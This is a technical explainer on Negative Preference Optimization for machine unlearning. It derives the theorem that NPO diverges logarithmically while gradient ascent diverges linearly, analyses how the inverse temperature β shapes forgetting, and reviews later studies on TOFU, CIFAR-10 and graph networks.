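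Both sums run over the answer tokens only, and neither is divided by the answer's length. Averaging over tokens would divide R by |y|, so the updates would weaken much more slowly at the same β. At the first step R is zero for every answer, so the forget loss should be (2/β) log 2, or 13.9 at β = 0.1. A different value suggests a mistake or a source of randomness such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

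NPO's loss needs only one number from the frozen reference model for each forget answer, so a developer can compute these numbers once before training and then unload the reference model. This avoids keeping a second copy of the network available during training, which Yang and colleagues list as a drawback of NPO.

In their TOFU experiments, Zhang and colleagues repeated this step for ten epochs with an effective batch size of 32. The learning rate rose linearly to 10⁻⁵ during the first epoch, then fell linearly. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. This preserves the relative weights of examples within a batch, but when all the weights shrink together, it partly offsets the resulting decrease in update size.

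## What does the "exponentially slower" theorem prove?

Zhang and colleagues turn the fading weight into a theorem about speed. In a simple classifier, they prove, gradient ascent moves away from the starting model in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO moves away in proportion to the logarithm of that number. A model with a single variable already shows where the logarithm comes from. (The one-variable model is only an illustration and does not appear in their paper.)

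### One answer, one variable

Suppose the forget set contains a single answer y, and the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) always has length 1. Let u = −R be the number of nats by which unlearning has lowered the answer's log-likelihood. Suppose also that training follows gradient flow instead of discrete steps, so the parameters move continuously along the negative gradient of the loss at a speed equal to the gradient's length. Time t then corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

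Under gradient ascent u grows at a constant rate of 1, so u = t. Under NPO the rate is the adaptive weight W:

du/dt = 2 / (1 + e^{βu})

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^{βu} and integrating from u = 0 gives

βu + e^{βu} − 1 = 2βt

While βu is well below 1, e^{βu} is close to 1 + βu and the equation reduces to u ≈ t, so NPO starts out as fast as gradient ascent. Later the exponential dominates the left side, and u ≈ (1/β) log(2βt). For β = 1, NPO has lowered the log-likelihood by about 2.9 nats at t = 10, 5.3 at t = 100 and 7.6 at t = 1,000, compared with 10, 100 and 1,000 nats for gradient ascent. Each further tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3/β nats under NPO.

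The phrase "exponentially slower" is easiest to understand by comparing how long each method takes to cover a given distance. Gradient ascent lowers the log-likelihood by 20 nats by t = 20, while NPO with β = 1 takes until about t = 243 million.

At late times e^{βu} is close to 2βt, so the weight W is close to 1/(βt). The growth is logarithmic because adding up terms proportional to 1/t gives a logarithm. Gradient ascent with a learning rate that shrinks like 1/t would therefore also diverge logarithmically, but it would slow down every answer at the same time, whereas W acts on each answer separately.

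### The lower bound and the tail

Fan and colleagues say that NPO's lower bound helps prevent collapse and that its fading weight controls the speed of divergence. In the one-variable flow, we can calculate how much slowing comes from the bound alone.

Take any smooth loss ℓ(u) with a lower bound, and let M be the difference between its starting value and that bound. In gradient flow du/dt = −ℓ′(u), so the loss falls at the rate (du/dt)². Since the loss can fall by at most M in total, the integral of (du/dt)² over all time is at most M. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the distance:

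u(t) = ∫ (du/ds) ds ≤ √t · √(∫ (du/ds)² ds) ≤ √(Mt)

with both integrals running from 0 to t.

The same inequality also shows that u grows strictly more slowly than √t. Applied from a late time s, after which the loss falls by only a small further amount ε, it gives u(t) ≤ u(s) + √(εt). Choosing a later s makes ε as small as we like, so u/√t goes to zero.

The argument doesn't depend on convexity, although the loss is usually convex, as NPO's is. It also works for any number of parameters if u is replaced by the distance from the starting model. So under gradient flow, a lower bound on the loss is enough by itself to rule out linear divergence.

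A bounded loss isn't enough to make u grow logarithmically. For NPO at β = 1, M is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, so the inequality allows u to reach 37 at t = 1,000, but the true value is 7.6. The difference comes from the tail of the loss, which is how the loss approaches its bound as u grows. NPO's loss has an exponential tail because it is close to (2/β)e^{−βu} for large u.

The loss 1/(1 − R), which equals 1/(1 + u), is also convex and bounded below by zero, but its slope fades only like 1/(1 + u)². Under the flow, u = (1 + 3t)^{1/3} − 1, which grows like the cube root of time. More generally, the loss (1 + u)^{−k}/k is bounded below for every positive k and makes u grow like t^{1/(k+2)}. When k is close to zero, u grows almost as fast as √t.

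A loss with no lower bound can also slow the divergence. For R at or below zero, −log(1 − R) equals −log(1 + u), which goes to minus infinity as the answer becomes less likely. But its slope shrinks as 1/(1 + u), and solving the flow gives u = √(1 + 2t) − 1. The table gives u for all four losses, which start with slopes of the same size.

| Time t | R (gradient ascent), no bound | −log(1 − R), no bound | 1/(1 − R), bounded | NPO at β = 1, bounded |
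|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 13.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 43.7 | 13.4 | 7.6 |

At t = 1,000, the unbounded loss in the third column has moved the answer less than a twentieth as far as gradient ascent. At t = 10, the loss 1/(1 − R) is even slower than NPO because its slope shrinks sooner at the start. NPO becomes the slower of the two only later, because its slope eventually shrinks exponentially. So a lower bound is neither necessary for growth slower than linear nor sufficient for logarithmic growth. The growth rate depends on how quickly the slope shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

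NPO's exponential tail comes from the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model. A model of human choices based on the normal distribution would give a thinner tail, and u would grow like √(log t). Nothing about unlearning makes logarithmic growth the right speed.

### What the theorem states

Theorem 2 in Zhang and colleagues' paper concerns logistic regression. The classifier assigns an input x, a vector of d numbers, to the label 0 or 1, with

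π_θ(y = 1 | x) = σ(θ·x)

The forget set contains n examples (x_i, y_i), and X is the matrix whose rows are the forget inputs. Training starts from weights θ_init and runs plain gradient descent with step size η on either the GA loss or the NPO loss, without a retain loss. The theorem assumes the following:

- There are no more forget examples than dimensions (n ≤ d), and the matrix XXᵀ is invertible, which means that no forget input is a linear combination of the others.
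- The length of θ_init is at most B_θ, and the length of every forget input lies between two positive numbers b_x and B_x.
- The forget inputs are nearly orthogonal: |x_i·x_j| ≤ C_0/n for every pair of different inputs.
- For the NPO half, η is at most 1.

The theorem measures the distance between two weight vectors in a norm that depends on the forget inputs. If the weights move by v, the distance is

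‖v‖_{XᵀX} = √(vᵀXᵀXv) = √(Σ_i (x_i·v)²)

Each term x_i·v is the change in the classifier's score for one forget input, so the norm combines the score changes over the forget set. If the forget set had two inputs, with score changes of 3 and 4, the norm would be √(3² + 4²) = 5.

For every number of steps t ≥ 1, the distance under gradient ascent satisfies

C_1 ηt/√n ≤ ‖θ_t − θ_init‖_{XᵀX} ≤ C_2 ηt/√n

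and under NPO it satisfies

(√n/β) log(1 + C_a ηt/n) ≤ ‖θ_t − θ_init‖_{XᵀX} ≤ (√n/β) log(1 + C_b ηt/n)

The constants are positive. They depend on B_θ, b_x and B_x, and for NPO also on β, but not on t, n or d. (The theorem itself leaves the factor 1/β inside an unnamed constant; the lemma behind it gives the value.)

The powers of n come from averaging. Both losses are means over the forget set, so with 100 examples, each example receives a hundredth of the step. If all 100 scores change by about the same amount, combining them under the square root multiplies that amount by 10. The GA distance is therefore proportional to ηt/10.

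The theorem describes how fast the weights move. It doesn't involve the retain set or any measure of the model's remaining abilities, so applying it to collapse requires assuming that the weights' distance from their starting point causes the damage.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with the gradient of one example's log-likelihood. Write p_i for the probability that the classifier gives to the true label of example i. Then

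∇log π_θ(y_i|x_i) = ±(1 − p_i) x_i

with a plus sign for label 1 and a minus sign for label 0. This is the toy classifier's factor 1 − p again, and NPO only multiplies the gradient by W_i. Under both methods, every update is therefore a weighted sum of the forget inputs, and the weights can never leave the space that those inputs span.

Within that space, if the inputs are nearly orthogonal and have lengths between b_x and B_x, the theorem's norm matches Euclidean length up to constant factors. The theorem would then also give linear and logarithmic growth for parameter divergence measured by Euclidean length.

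Now let m_i be the amount by which unlearning has lowered the true label's score on example i. It starts at zero, and the distance in the theorem equals √(Σ_i m_i²). One training step increases m_i by

(η/n) · [ ‖x_i‖² (1 − p_i) W_i + Σ_{j≠i} ±(x_i·x_j)(1 − p_j) W_j ]

where W_i = 1 for gradient ascent. The term before the sum is the push from the example's own gradient. The sum is interference from the other examples, whose updates also change the score of x_i unless the inputs are exactly orthogonal. Most of the work in the proof goes into keeping this interference below half of the example's own push. Each example then moves at between half and one and a half times the speed it would have alone, and the problem comes down to n separate one-variable problems.

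**Gradient ascent.** The assumptions limit the size of the starting scores to B_θB_x, so no p_i starts very close to 1, and the factor 1 − p_i starts above some positive constant. Suppose all inputs have length 1 and no starting probability exceeds 0.99. Each example's own push is then at least 0.01 (before multiplication by η/n). The interference is a sum of n − 1 terms, each at most C_0/n, so it stays below C_0. Choosing C_0 = 0.005 keeps it below half of the push.

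Every step therefore lowers every true label's score, which makes every p_i smaller and every 1 − p_i larger. By induction, the lower limit on the push holds at every later step. The push also has an upper limit, since 1 − p_i cannot exceed 1. Each step thus adds between C_1η/n and C_2η/n to every m_i, and t steps add between C_1ηt/n and C_2ηt/n. Combining the n examples under the square root gives the linear bounds.

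**The NPO weight.** The step under NPO also contains W_i. Once the true label's score has started to fall, p_i lies between two constant multiples of e^{−m_i}. The denominator of W_i, p_i^β + p_{ref,i}^β, lies between p_{ref,i}^β and twice that amount, because p_i is no larger than the starting probability p_{ref,i}. Together these facts give

C_5 e^{−βm_i} ≤ W_i ≤ C_6 e^{−βm_i}

The weight thus decays exponentially in m_i, just as W decays exponentially in u in the one-variable flow. The proof uses this decay and never uses the lower bound on the NPO loss.

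Gradient ascent gives all examples broadly similar weight, but NPO might not. Suppose β = 1, and one example has m = 10 while another has m = 2. The second example's weight is then about e⁸, or 3,000, times as large. If the two inputs have length 1 and an inner product of only 0.001, the second example's gradient changes the first example's score about three times as much as the first example's own gradient does. Near-orthogonality therefore can't limit interference under NPO unless all the examples are forgotten at about the same pace.

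Zhang and colleagues therefore carry a further claim through their induction. At each step t, they assume that every m_i lies within a fixed distance of

(1/β) log(1 + ηt/n)

Any two values of m_i then differ by at most a constant, and so any two weights differ by at most a constant factor. A sufficiently small C_0 now keeps the interference below half of each example's own push, and the next step satisfies

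C_7 (η/n) e^{−βm_i} ≤ increase in m_i ≤ C_8 (η/n) e^{−βm_i}

Fixing the constants in the right order avoids an apparent circularity, even though C_0 depends on how far apart the examples can drift, and that drift depends on the interference. C_7 and C_8 only require the interference to be less than half of the push. They determine how far apart the examples can drift, and C_0 can then be chosen to suit that spread.

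**The two differential equations.** It remains to turn the limits on a single step into limits after t steps. The proof compares the sequence of steps with two continuous curves:

dm/dt = C_7 (η/n) e^{−βm}, with solution m = (1/β) log(1 + βC_7 ηt/n)

dm/dt = C′ (η/n) e^{−βm}, with solution m = (1/β) log(1 + βC′ ηt/n)

The curve with C_7 stays below the true m_i, and the curve with C′ stays above it. Joining successive values of m_i with straight lines gives a path to compare with both curves.

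C′ has to be somewhat larger than C_8. During a discrete step, m_i moves at the speed set at the start of the step, whereas the speed of the continuous curve fades along the way. With C_8 alone, the discrete path could get ahead. The condition η ≤ 1 limits how far m_i can move in one step, so a constant factor is enough to make up the difference. (Zhang and colleagues use the factor 1 + e^{C_8}. For large β the exponent should contain β as well, but this only changes a constant that may depend on β anyway.)

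Both solutions stay within a fixed distance of (1/β) log(1 + ηt/n), which is the condition required for the next induction step. Combining the n examples then gives the theorem's logarithmic bounds, with C_a = βC_7 and C_b = βC′.

### What follows from the bounds

The theorem bounds NPO's distance from below as well as above, and the lower bound also goes to infinity, so NPO does diverge in this setting, though only logarithmically. With no retain loss to counteract this, the weights never settle, and the classifier becomes ever more certain of the wrong label.

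The theorem's NPO result is more precise than its gradient ascent result in one respect. The upper and lower bounds for gradient ascent differ by a constant factor, so the gap between them widens as training continues, whereas the bounds on each m_i for NPO never differ by more than (1/β) log(C_b/C_a). In the long run, every tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3/β to each m_i, whatever the forget inputs are, as in the one-variable flow.

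The other constants depend on β, so the comparison applies when β stays fixed and the number of steps grows. It doesn't establish how soon NPO becomes much slower than gradient ascent, and over short distances the difference can be small. In the one-variable flow at β = 0.1, NPO takes until about t = 42 to lower the log-likelihood by 20 nats, about twice as long as gradient ascent. Lowering it by 100 nats takes until about t = 110,000, compared with t = 100 for gradient ascent.

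### Ordinary logistic regression also grows logarithmically

The NPO half of the theorem closely resembles a standard result about logistic regression. If a linear boundary separates the two labels perfectly, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss, because scaling up the weights that separate them always makes the correct predictions more confident. Gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, but the gradient shrinks as the predictions improve, so the norm of the weights grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

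The theorem's conditions guarantee that the forget inputs are separable in this way for any labels. Since XXᵀ is invertible, any set of scores on the n inputs has a weight vector that produces it, including scores with all the signs reversed. One could therefore unlearn by flipping every forget label and training normally. The loss for an example would be −log(1 − p), where p is still the probability of the original label, and its gradient would push the original label's score down with strength p.

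NPO at β = 1 pushes with a strength of

W(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p) / (p + p_ref)

which is close to 2p/p_ref once p is small. Both pushes are then proportional to p, and both make the score fall logarithmically with time. For a label that the model had memorised well, with p_ref near 1, NPO pushes about twice as hard. Changing β changes the rate at which NPO's push fades, and so the factor in front of the logarithm.

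In the theorem's setting, then, plain training on the wrong labels would avoid linear divergence just as well as NPO. The theorem distinguishes losses whose gradient fades once the label is unlikely from losses whose gradient doesn't. A language model has no single opposite answer to train on, so NPO has the advantage there that its gradient fades without needing a replacement answer. The theorem's comparison cannot show this advantage, because a classifier with two labels always has a replacement available.

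### Later analyses

Fan and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the NPO paper, extend the calculation to answers of different lengths in an appendix on SimNPO. They ignore the reference model, or equivalently assume that it gives the forget answer a probability near 1, and assume that the average log-likelihood per token is linear in the parameters. The argument is a heuristic, which they introduce with the words "loosely speaking". For an answer of |y| tokens, it gives an average log-likelihood per token of

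−(1/(β|y|)) log(1 + 2β|y|²t)

Multiplying by |y| gives the log-likelihood of the whole answer, −(1/β) log(1 + 2β|y|²t). At late times, this is nearly the one-variable solution with t replaced by |y|²t. A longer answer has more tokens contributing to its gradient, and a larger gradient moves it further in each step.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of steps NPO needs to bring the average probability per token down to one half is roughly proportional to 1/|y|, so that NPO unlearns long answers faster than short ones. This approximation only holds while β|y| is small. Solving their formula without it gives a time of

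(2^{β|y|} − 1) / (2β|y|²)

At β = 0.1, the time falls from 0.083 for a 5-token answer to 0.038 for a 20-token answer, as predicted, but rises to 0.51 for a 100-token answer. Lowering the average probability of a very long answer to one half requires a large drop in its total log-likelihood, and by then W is so small that the larger gradient no longer makes up for it.

For SimNPO, which divides the log-likelihood by the answer's length, the same reasoning gives a step count that doesn't depend on length. Fan and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the unlearned and original models on TOFU's Forget05 task. It grew at similar, roughly logarithmic rates under NPO and SimNPO, and more slowly than under gradient ascent. This result agrees with the heuristic but doesn't test the heuristic's assumptions.

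A different group, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, proved another result about logistic regression. Their method, influence-guided machine unlearning, weights each forget example by an estimate of how much it helps the model fit the forget set. They bound the distance from the starting weights, in the same norm, for gradient ascent, NPO and their own method. In their theorem, K = XXᵀ has largest eigenvalue λ_max, each step uses one example, and w_max is the largest weight that the method gives to any example. After t steps the distance is at most

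ηt√n · λ_max · w_max

The short proof uses the facts that each example contributes at most t times in t steps and that 1 − p never exceeds 1. The examples need not be nearly orthogonal, because the eigenvalue covers the worst possible interference. The proof also allows n to exceed the number of dimensions.

This bound is linear in t even for NPO, which is consistent with the logarithm because the bound is only an upper limit, and a logarithmic curve can stay below a straight line. The proof treats each NPO weight as a fixed number. With fixed weights, NPO would be gradient ascent with a different step size for each example, and its divergence would actually be linear, however small the weights were. The logarithm in Theorem 2 depends entirely on W shrinking during training. The *IMU* paper states that its bounds are not meant to rank the speeds of the three methods.

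For that comparison, it relies on experiments, including one in which an image classifier had to forget a whole category of the CIFAR-10 dataset. NPO quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten category down to about 2.4 percent, where it levelled off, but accuracy on the test images kept falling, from 92.0 to 85.9 percent. The new method, influence-guided unlearning, kept test accuracy at about 92.6 percent. NPO's weights may have kept moving after the category was forgotten, which could explain the continued decline, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause. Influence-guided unlearning also had an advantage in this comparison because it changes only the last layer of the network and so has less opportunity to damage the rest.

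## What does the inverse temperature β control?

The logarithmic growth in Theorem 2 holds for any fixed positive β, but β determines how soon it begins. NPO behaves like gradient ascent for a whole training run if β is very small, and nearly stops after the first few steps if β is very large.

### The limit of small β

Proposition 1 in the paper by Zhang and colleagues describes what happens as β goes to zero. For any fixed parameters θ,

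L_NPO(θ) − (2/β) log 2 → L_GA(θ) − (mean over the forget set of log π_ref(y|x))

∇L_NPO(θ) → ∇L_GA(θ)

The reference model stays fixed during training, so the mean on the right is a constant.

For the proof, take one example with log-ratio R. Subtracting (2/β) log 2 from its loss divides the expression inside the logarithm by 2:

(2/β) log((1 + e^{βR})/2) = (2/β) log(1 + (e^{βR} − 1)/2)

As β goes to zero, e^{βR} − 1 approaches βR, and log(1 + s) is close to s when s is small. The right side therefore tends to (2/β) · (βR/2) = R. Averaging R over the forget set gives the GA loss minus the mean log-likelihood under the reference model. NPO multiplies each example's GA gradient by W = 2σ(βR), which tends to 1 because σ(0) = 1/2.

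Keeping one more term of the expansion shows how good the approximation is at a given β:

(2/β) log(1 + e^{βR}) = (2/β) log 2 + R + βR²/4 − …

At β = 0.1, the extra term is only 0.025 nats when R = −1, but it is 2.5 nats when R = −10, a quarter of the size of R.

The constant (2/β) log 2 grows without limit as β approaches 0. It is 13.9 at β = 0.1, 139 at β = 0.01 and 1,386 at β = 0.001. This doesn't affect training, because the constant doesn't depend on θ and adds nothing to the gradient. It only shifts the loss curve upwards, so loss values from runs with different β aren't directly comparable.

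The constant is also the starting loss of every example, so training can lower an example's loss by at most that amount. The NPO loss has a lower bound at every positive β, but at β = 0.001 the bound is so far below the starting loss that it offers little protection. At this β, W is still 0.90 after an answer's log-probability has fallen by 200 nats.

### The limit of large β

As β grows, the loss of one example tends to

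2 · max(R, 0)

To see this for a positive R, take e^{βR} out of the logarithm:

(2/β) log(1 + e^{βR}) = 2R + (2/β) log(1 + e^{−βR})

The last term goes to zero as β grows. For R at or below zero, e^{βR} is at most 1, so the loss is at most (2/β) log 2, which also goes to zero.

As β goes to infinity, the loss becomes flat at zero wherever the answer is less likely than it was before unlearning. The weight W tends to 0 for negative R and to 2 for positive R, and stays at 1 when R is zero. R is zero at the start of unlearning, so even at very large β the first step is as big as a gradient ascent step, but it may be the only step with much effect. At β = 10, W is 0.54 after the answer's log-probability falls by 0.1 nats and 0.00009 after it falls by 1 nat.

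A loss like this could keep the forget answers from becoming more likely when the model trains on other data, but it would remove very little of what the model already knows.

### 1/β as a distance in nats

W depends on β and R only through their product, so the drop in R needed to reach a given W is proportional to 1/β. Until R has fallen by about 1/β, NPO behaves much like gradient ascent. W is 0.54 at R = −1/β, about 0.10 at R = −2.9/β and 0.01 at R = −5.3/β. These points lie 10, 29 and 53 nats below the start at β = 0.1, and 1, 2.9 and 5.3 nats below it at β = 1.

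The one-variable flow from the previous section shows what this means over time. The table gives the fall in the answer's log-likelihood, in nats.

| Time t | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 7.6 | 0.99 |

At t = 10, NPO with β = 0.1 is still fairly close to gradient ascent, while NPO with β = 1 has already slowed down a lot. The NPO columns all show the same curve at different scales. Dividing β by 10 multiplies both the distance and the time by 10, so β = 1 reaches 2.9 nats at t = 10 and β = 0.1 reaches 29 nats at t = 100.

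This makes it hard to judge β separately from the length of the run. If t stays well below 1/β, the run ends before NPO slows down, and any smaller β would give almost the same result. The learning rate matters in the same way, since t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

With a retain loss, β also affects where training settles. If the retain gradient pushes an answer's probability back up with a tenth of the strength of the unweighted forget gradient, the two balance when W has fallen to 0.1. By then the answer's log-probability has dropped by about 29 nats for β = 0.1 and 2.9 nats for β = 1. Both gradients change during training in a real network, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that halving β would roughly double the depth of forgetting.

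If an implementation leaves out the factor 2/β, a sweep over β also changes the weight of the forget loss relative to the retain loss, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### What researchers have tried

Zhang and colleagues varied β in a synthetic classification task with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. The inputs were random 16-dimensional vectors, and the model was a logistic regression on 128 fixed random features. For each run, they plotted the path of two KL divergences between the retrained and unlearned models, one on forget inputs and one on retain inputs. Every path started at 1.70 on forget inputs and 0.02 on retain inputs. As β decreased, NPO's path moved towards that of gradient ascent, as Proposition 1 predicts.

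They also chose β by grid search in two versions of the task. The search selected β = 1 with a learning rate of 0.005 when the forget and retain inputs came from well-separated distributions, and β = 10 with a learning rate of 0.05 when both came from the same distribution. In the one-variable flow, the 2,000 steps they ran would lower the log-likelihood by 2.9 nats with the first pair of values and by 0.76 nats with the second. A smaller drop makes sense in the second version, because any change to the predictions on forget inputs also changes them on retain inputs. But the learning rate changed along with β, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of β.

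Wang and colleagues varied β in language models and measured the effects of each update using their gradient dot products on Forget05. A larger β made the effects smaller on both the forget set and the retained data, and made them fade sooner. At β = 1 or 2, NPO had nearly converged by step 15 of about 60. As β decreased, the effects grew and the damage to the retained data came closer in size to the damage to the forget set, as under gradient ascent.

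The same paper tested ten values of β between 0.05 and 10 on TOFU. The table shows some of the results for Llama-2-7B, measured by extraction strength. Extraction strength is high when the model needs little prompting to reproduce the original text, so lower is better on the forget set.

| β | Forget01 | Forget05 | Forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
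| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The differences on Forget05 and Forget10 are surprisingly small for a 200-fold range of β, probably in large part because of the evaluation method. To compare the runs fairly, Wang and colleagues blended each unlearned model's parameters with the original ones, allowing performance on retained data to drop by at most 5 percent. Blending pulls an overly aggressive run back towards the original model, which undoes part of the effect of a small β. It also undoes a lot of forgetting. In the earlier comparison with TNPO, the token-wise variant, NPO at β = 0.5 reached 0.08 on Forget05 but did much more damage to retained data.

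On Llama-2-7B, the best β rises with the size of the forget set, from 0.05 on Forget01 to 0.5 (narrowly) on Forget05 and at least 5 on Forget10. The number of training steps also rises, from about 15 to about 125. This would fit the flow, in which a short run leaves little time for damage and a long one needs its updates slowed more. But the pattern doesn't hold for Phi-1.5, the smaller model in the study, where the best values were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. Wang and colleagues settled on 0.5 for every task and both models.

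The β values of 4 and 5 chosen for TNPO aren't comparable with NPO's, because TNPO applies β to each token and NPO applies it to the whole answer. In TNPO, β = 4 corresponds to a distance of 0.25 nats per token. In NPO, β = 0.5 corresponds to 2 nats for the whole answer, or 0.1 nats per token if the answer has 20 tokens. In this example, TNPO lets each token's log-probability fall further before the decline slows, despite the larger β.

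### The "default" of 0.9

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use NPO as a baseline with β = 0.9. They describe this value as the default of the original NPO paper and of MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark for models that process images and text, but the original paper doesn't state such a default. For TOFU, Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the original paper, give β = 0.1 for their DPO and KTO experiments and call it the commonly recognised optimum for DPO. They give no value for NPO by name, though they probably used 0.1 for it too. The configuration of the released code is a safer source for the value when reproducing their results.

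A β of 0.9 also has a different effect in Liu and colleagues' experiments, because their reference model is fine-tuned on only the retain set, so R starts above zero. Suppose the starting model gives an answer a log-likelihood of −2 and the retain-only model gives it −30. R is then 28, and W is almost exactly 2. W stays close to 2 until the answer's log-likelihood falls to within a few nats of −30, equals 1 at −30, and drops to 0.1 about 3 nats below that.

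In that setup, β controls how sharply NPO slows down around the retrained model's probability, which is a much better stopping point. A large β would even be an advantage. But the setup requires the retrained model, and a developer who had that model wouldn't need to unlearn anything.

### A warning about names

Zhang and colleagues call β the inverse temperature, so their "high-temperature limit" is the limit of small β. Fan and colleagues call β "the temperature parameter", although it appears in the same place in the formula. A recommendation to "raise the temperature" could therefore mean a smaller β in one paper and a larger β in another. The ambiguity can be resolved by checking the formula. If β multiplies the log-ratio inside the sigmoid, a larger β makes NPO slow down earlier.

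### Choosing β for a given answer length

Since 1/β is a distance in nats, a sensible way to choose β is to start from the distance D that the log-likelihood of a typical forget answer should fall. Setting β between 2/D and 3/D reduces W to between about 0.24 and 0.09 when the log-likelihood has fallen by D, so most of the slowing happens near the target. This rule follows from the formula for W, but no experiment supports it, so it is best used as the starting point for a sweep.

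If four tokens of a 20-token answer express the fact to be forgotten, lowering the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.01 reduces its log-probability by 4.5 nats. The total drop D is then 18 nats, which gives a β of 0.11 to 0.17. For a two-token answer with the same drop per token, D is 9 nats and β should be 0.22 to 0.33.

Unlearning verbatim text requires a much smaller β. If each token of a 200-token passage should lose 1 nat of log-probability, D is 200 and β should be 0.01 to 0.015. At β = 0.1, W would already fall to one half when the average token's probability had dropped from 0.9 to 0.85. No single β works well for a forget set whose answers vary greatly in length.

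Ideally, a developer would calculate D using the retrained model. Without one, they can roughly estimate it by asking the current model questions in the same format about people who don't exist, and measuring the log-likelihood of invented answers. If the invented answers average −25 and the forget answers average −2, D is about 23.

It helps to log the average R, average W, and retain loss during training. If β is too small, R falls steadily while W stays close to 1, and the retain loss starts to rise before W has dropped much. The forget loss can look harmless at this stage. At β = 0.01, it starts at 139 and is still at 120 when R reaches −20, although the answers have by then lost nearly as much probability as the gradient ascent loss would show.

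If β is too large, the forget loss and W both fall almost to zero within a few steps, and R levels off after a small drop. This can easily be mistaken for success. At β = 10, a drop of only 0.5 nats in the answer's log-probability reduces the loss by 99 percent, from 0.139 to 0.0013. For a 20-token answer that started at a probability of 0.9 per token, the average per-token probability is then still 0.88, so the model will probably still give the same answer.

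## How much of the theorem carries over to a language model?

Theorem 2 measures how far training moves a classifier's scores on the forget inputs and doesn't cover the retain set. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse under gradient ascent to its fast divergence, but to conclude that slow divergence prevents collapse, we also need an argument about how changes on the forget set affect everything else.

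### Distance and damage

In the theorem's classifier, every update is a weighted sum of forget inputs. A retained input that is orthogonal to all of them therefore keeps its score under both gradient ascent and NPO, even though gradient ascent diverges linearly.

Suppose the forget inputs have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, and a retained input has an inner product of 0.1 with one of them. The retained input's score then moves a tenth as much as that forget input's score. If gradient ascent has moved the forget score by 1,000 and NPO has moved it by 7.6, the retained score has moved by 100 under gradient ascent and by 0.76 under NPO. A change of 100 would overturn almost any prediction, while a change of 0.76 could flip only an uncertain one. The damage depends on both the distance and the overlap, and the theorem limits only the distance.

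*Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses NPO to make graph neural networks that predict links between items in a network forget particular links. Its Lemma 3.1 claims that performance on the retain set drops slowly once the forget links have become much less likely than at the start, because NPO's weight W is then far below 1. But in a pilot experiment on DBLP, a network of computer science publications, the predicted probability of the retained links fell along with that of the forget links. Chen, Lin and colleagues attribute this to the tight coupling between neighbouring links. When they chose only highly influential links to forget, the retained probabilities stayed stable. Both runs used the NPO loss, so its fading weight cannot explain the difference.

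A first-order calculation shows what the lemma leaves out. Let g_f be the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on one forget example, and g_r the average gradient of that loss on the retain set. As Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, write it, a small parameter change Δθ changes the retain loss by about g_r·Δθ. An NPO step on the forget example is Δθ = ηW g_f, so

change in retain loss ≈ ηW (g_r·g_f) = ηW ‖g_r‖ ‖g_f‖ cos φ

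where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A small W limits how much harm one step can do. The angle determines how much it actually does, and whether it does any. If the gradients are orthogonal, the step is harmless even at W = 1, and if the cosine is negative, the step improves the retain loss.

The same step lowers the log-likelihood of the forget answer by about ηW‖g_f‖². Dividing one change by the other gives the price of forgetting:

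increase in retain loss per nat forgotten ≈ (g_r·g_f) / ‖g_f‖²

Because the NPO weight W cancels out, NPO and gradient ascent starting from the same parameters do exactly the same damage to the retain set per nat of reduction in the forget answer's log-probability. With a single forget answer, no retain loss and continuous training, the two methods also follow the same path through parameter space, because W changes only the speed. Once NPO has lowered the answer's log-probability by 50 nats, the model is identical to the one gradient ascent produces at 50 nats. NPO helps in this case only because training is likely to end before the log-probability has fallen that far. With several forget answers, the weights differ between answers, so the two paths can diverge.

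Adding the retain loss gives the fading weight a more useful role. The step becomes Δθ = η(W g_f − g_r), which changes the retain loss by about

η(W g_r·g_f − ‖g_r‖²)

Suppose ‖g_r‖ = 1 and g_r·g_f = 3. GA+RT, where W is always 1, raises the retain loss by 2η at every step. NPO+RT starts to lower it once W is below 1/3, which at β = 0.1 happens when the answer's log-probability has fallen by about 16 nats. Both gradients change during a real run, so the numbers are only illustrative, but this is the most direct way for a shrinking W to preserve utility.

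Chen, Niu and colleagues also calculate when harm is unavoidable. Suppose a step of length at most r must raise the forget loss by at least Q. Every such step then raises the retain loss if

cos φ > √(1 − Q² / (r‖g_f‖)²)

If Q is half of the largest gain a step of this length could achieve, the threshold is a cosine of about 0.87. Below that threshold, some direction achieves the required forgetting without harming performance on the retain set, to first order. NPO without a retain loss steps along g_f regardless, which harms that performance whenever the cosine is positive.

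### Examples that share features

Theorem 2 allows inner products of at most C_0/n between different forget inputs. For the 400 question-answer pairs of Forget10 and C_0 = 0.005, the value used earlier to illustrate the proof, the limit is 0.0000125. Llama-2-7B's internal representations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors of length 1 in that many dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016, more than a thousand times the limit. The proof's constants are conservative, so growth may well remain logarithmic with larger inner products, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

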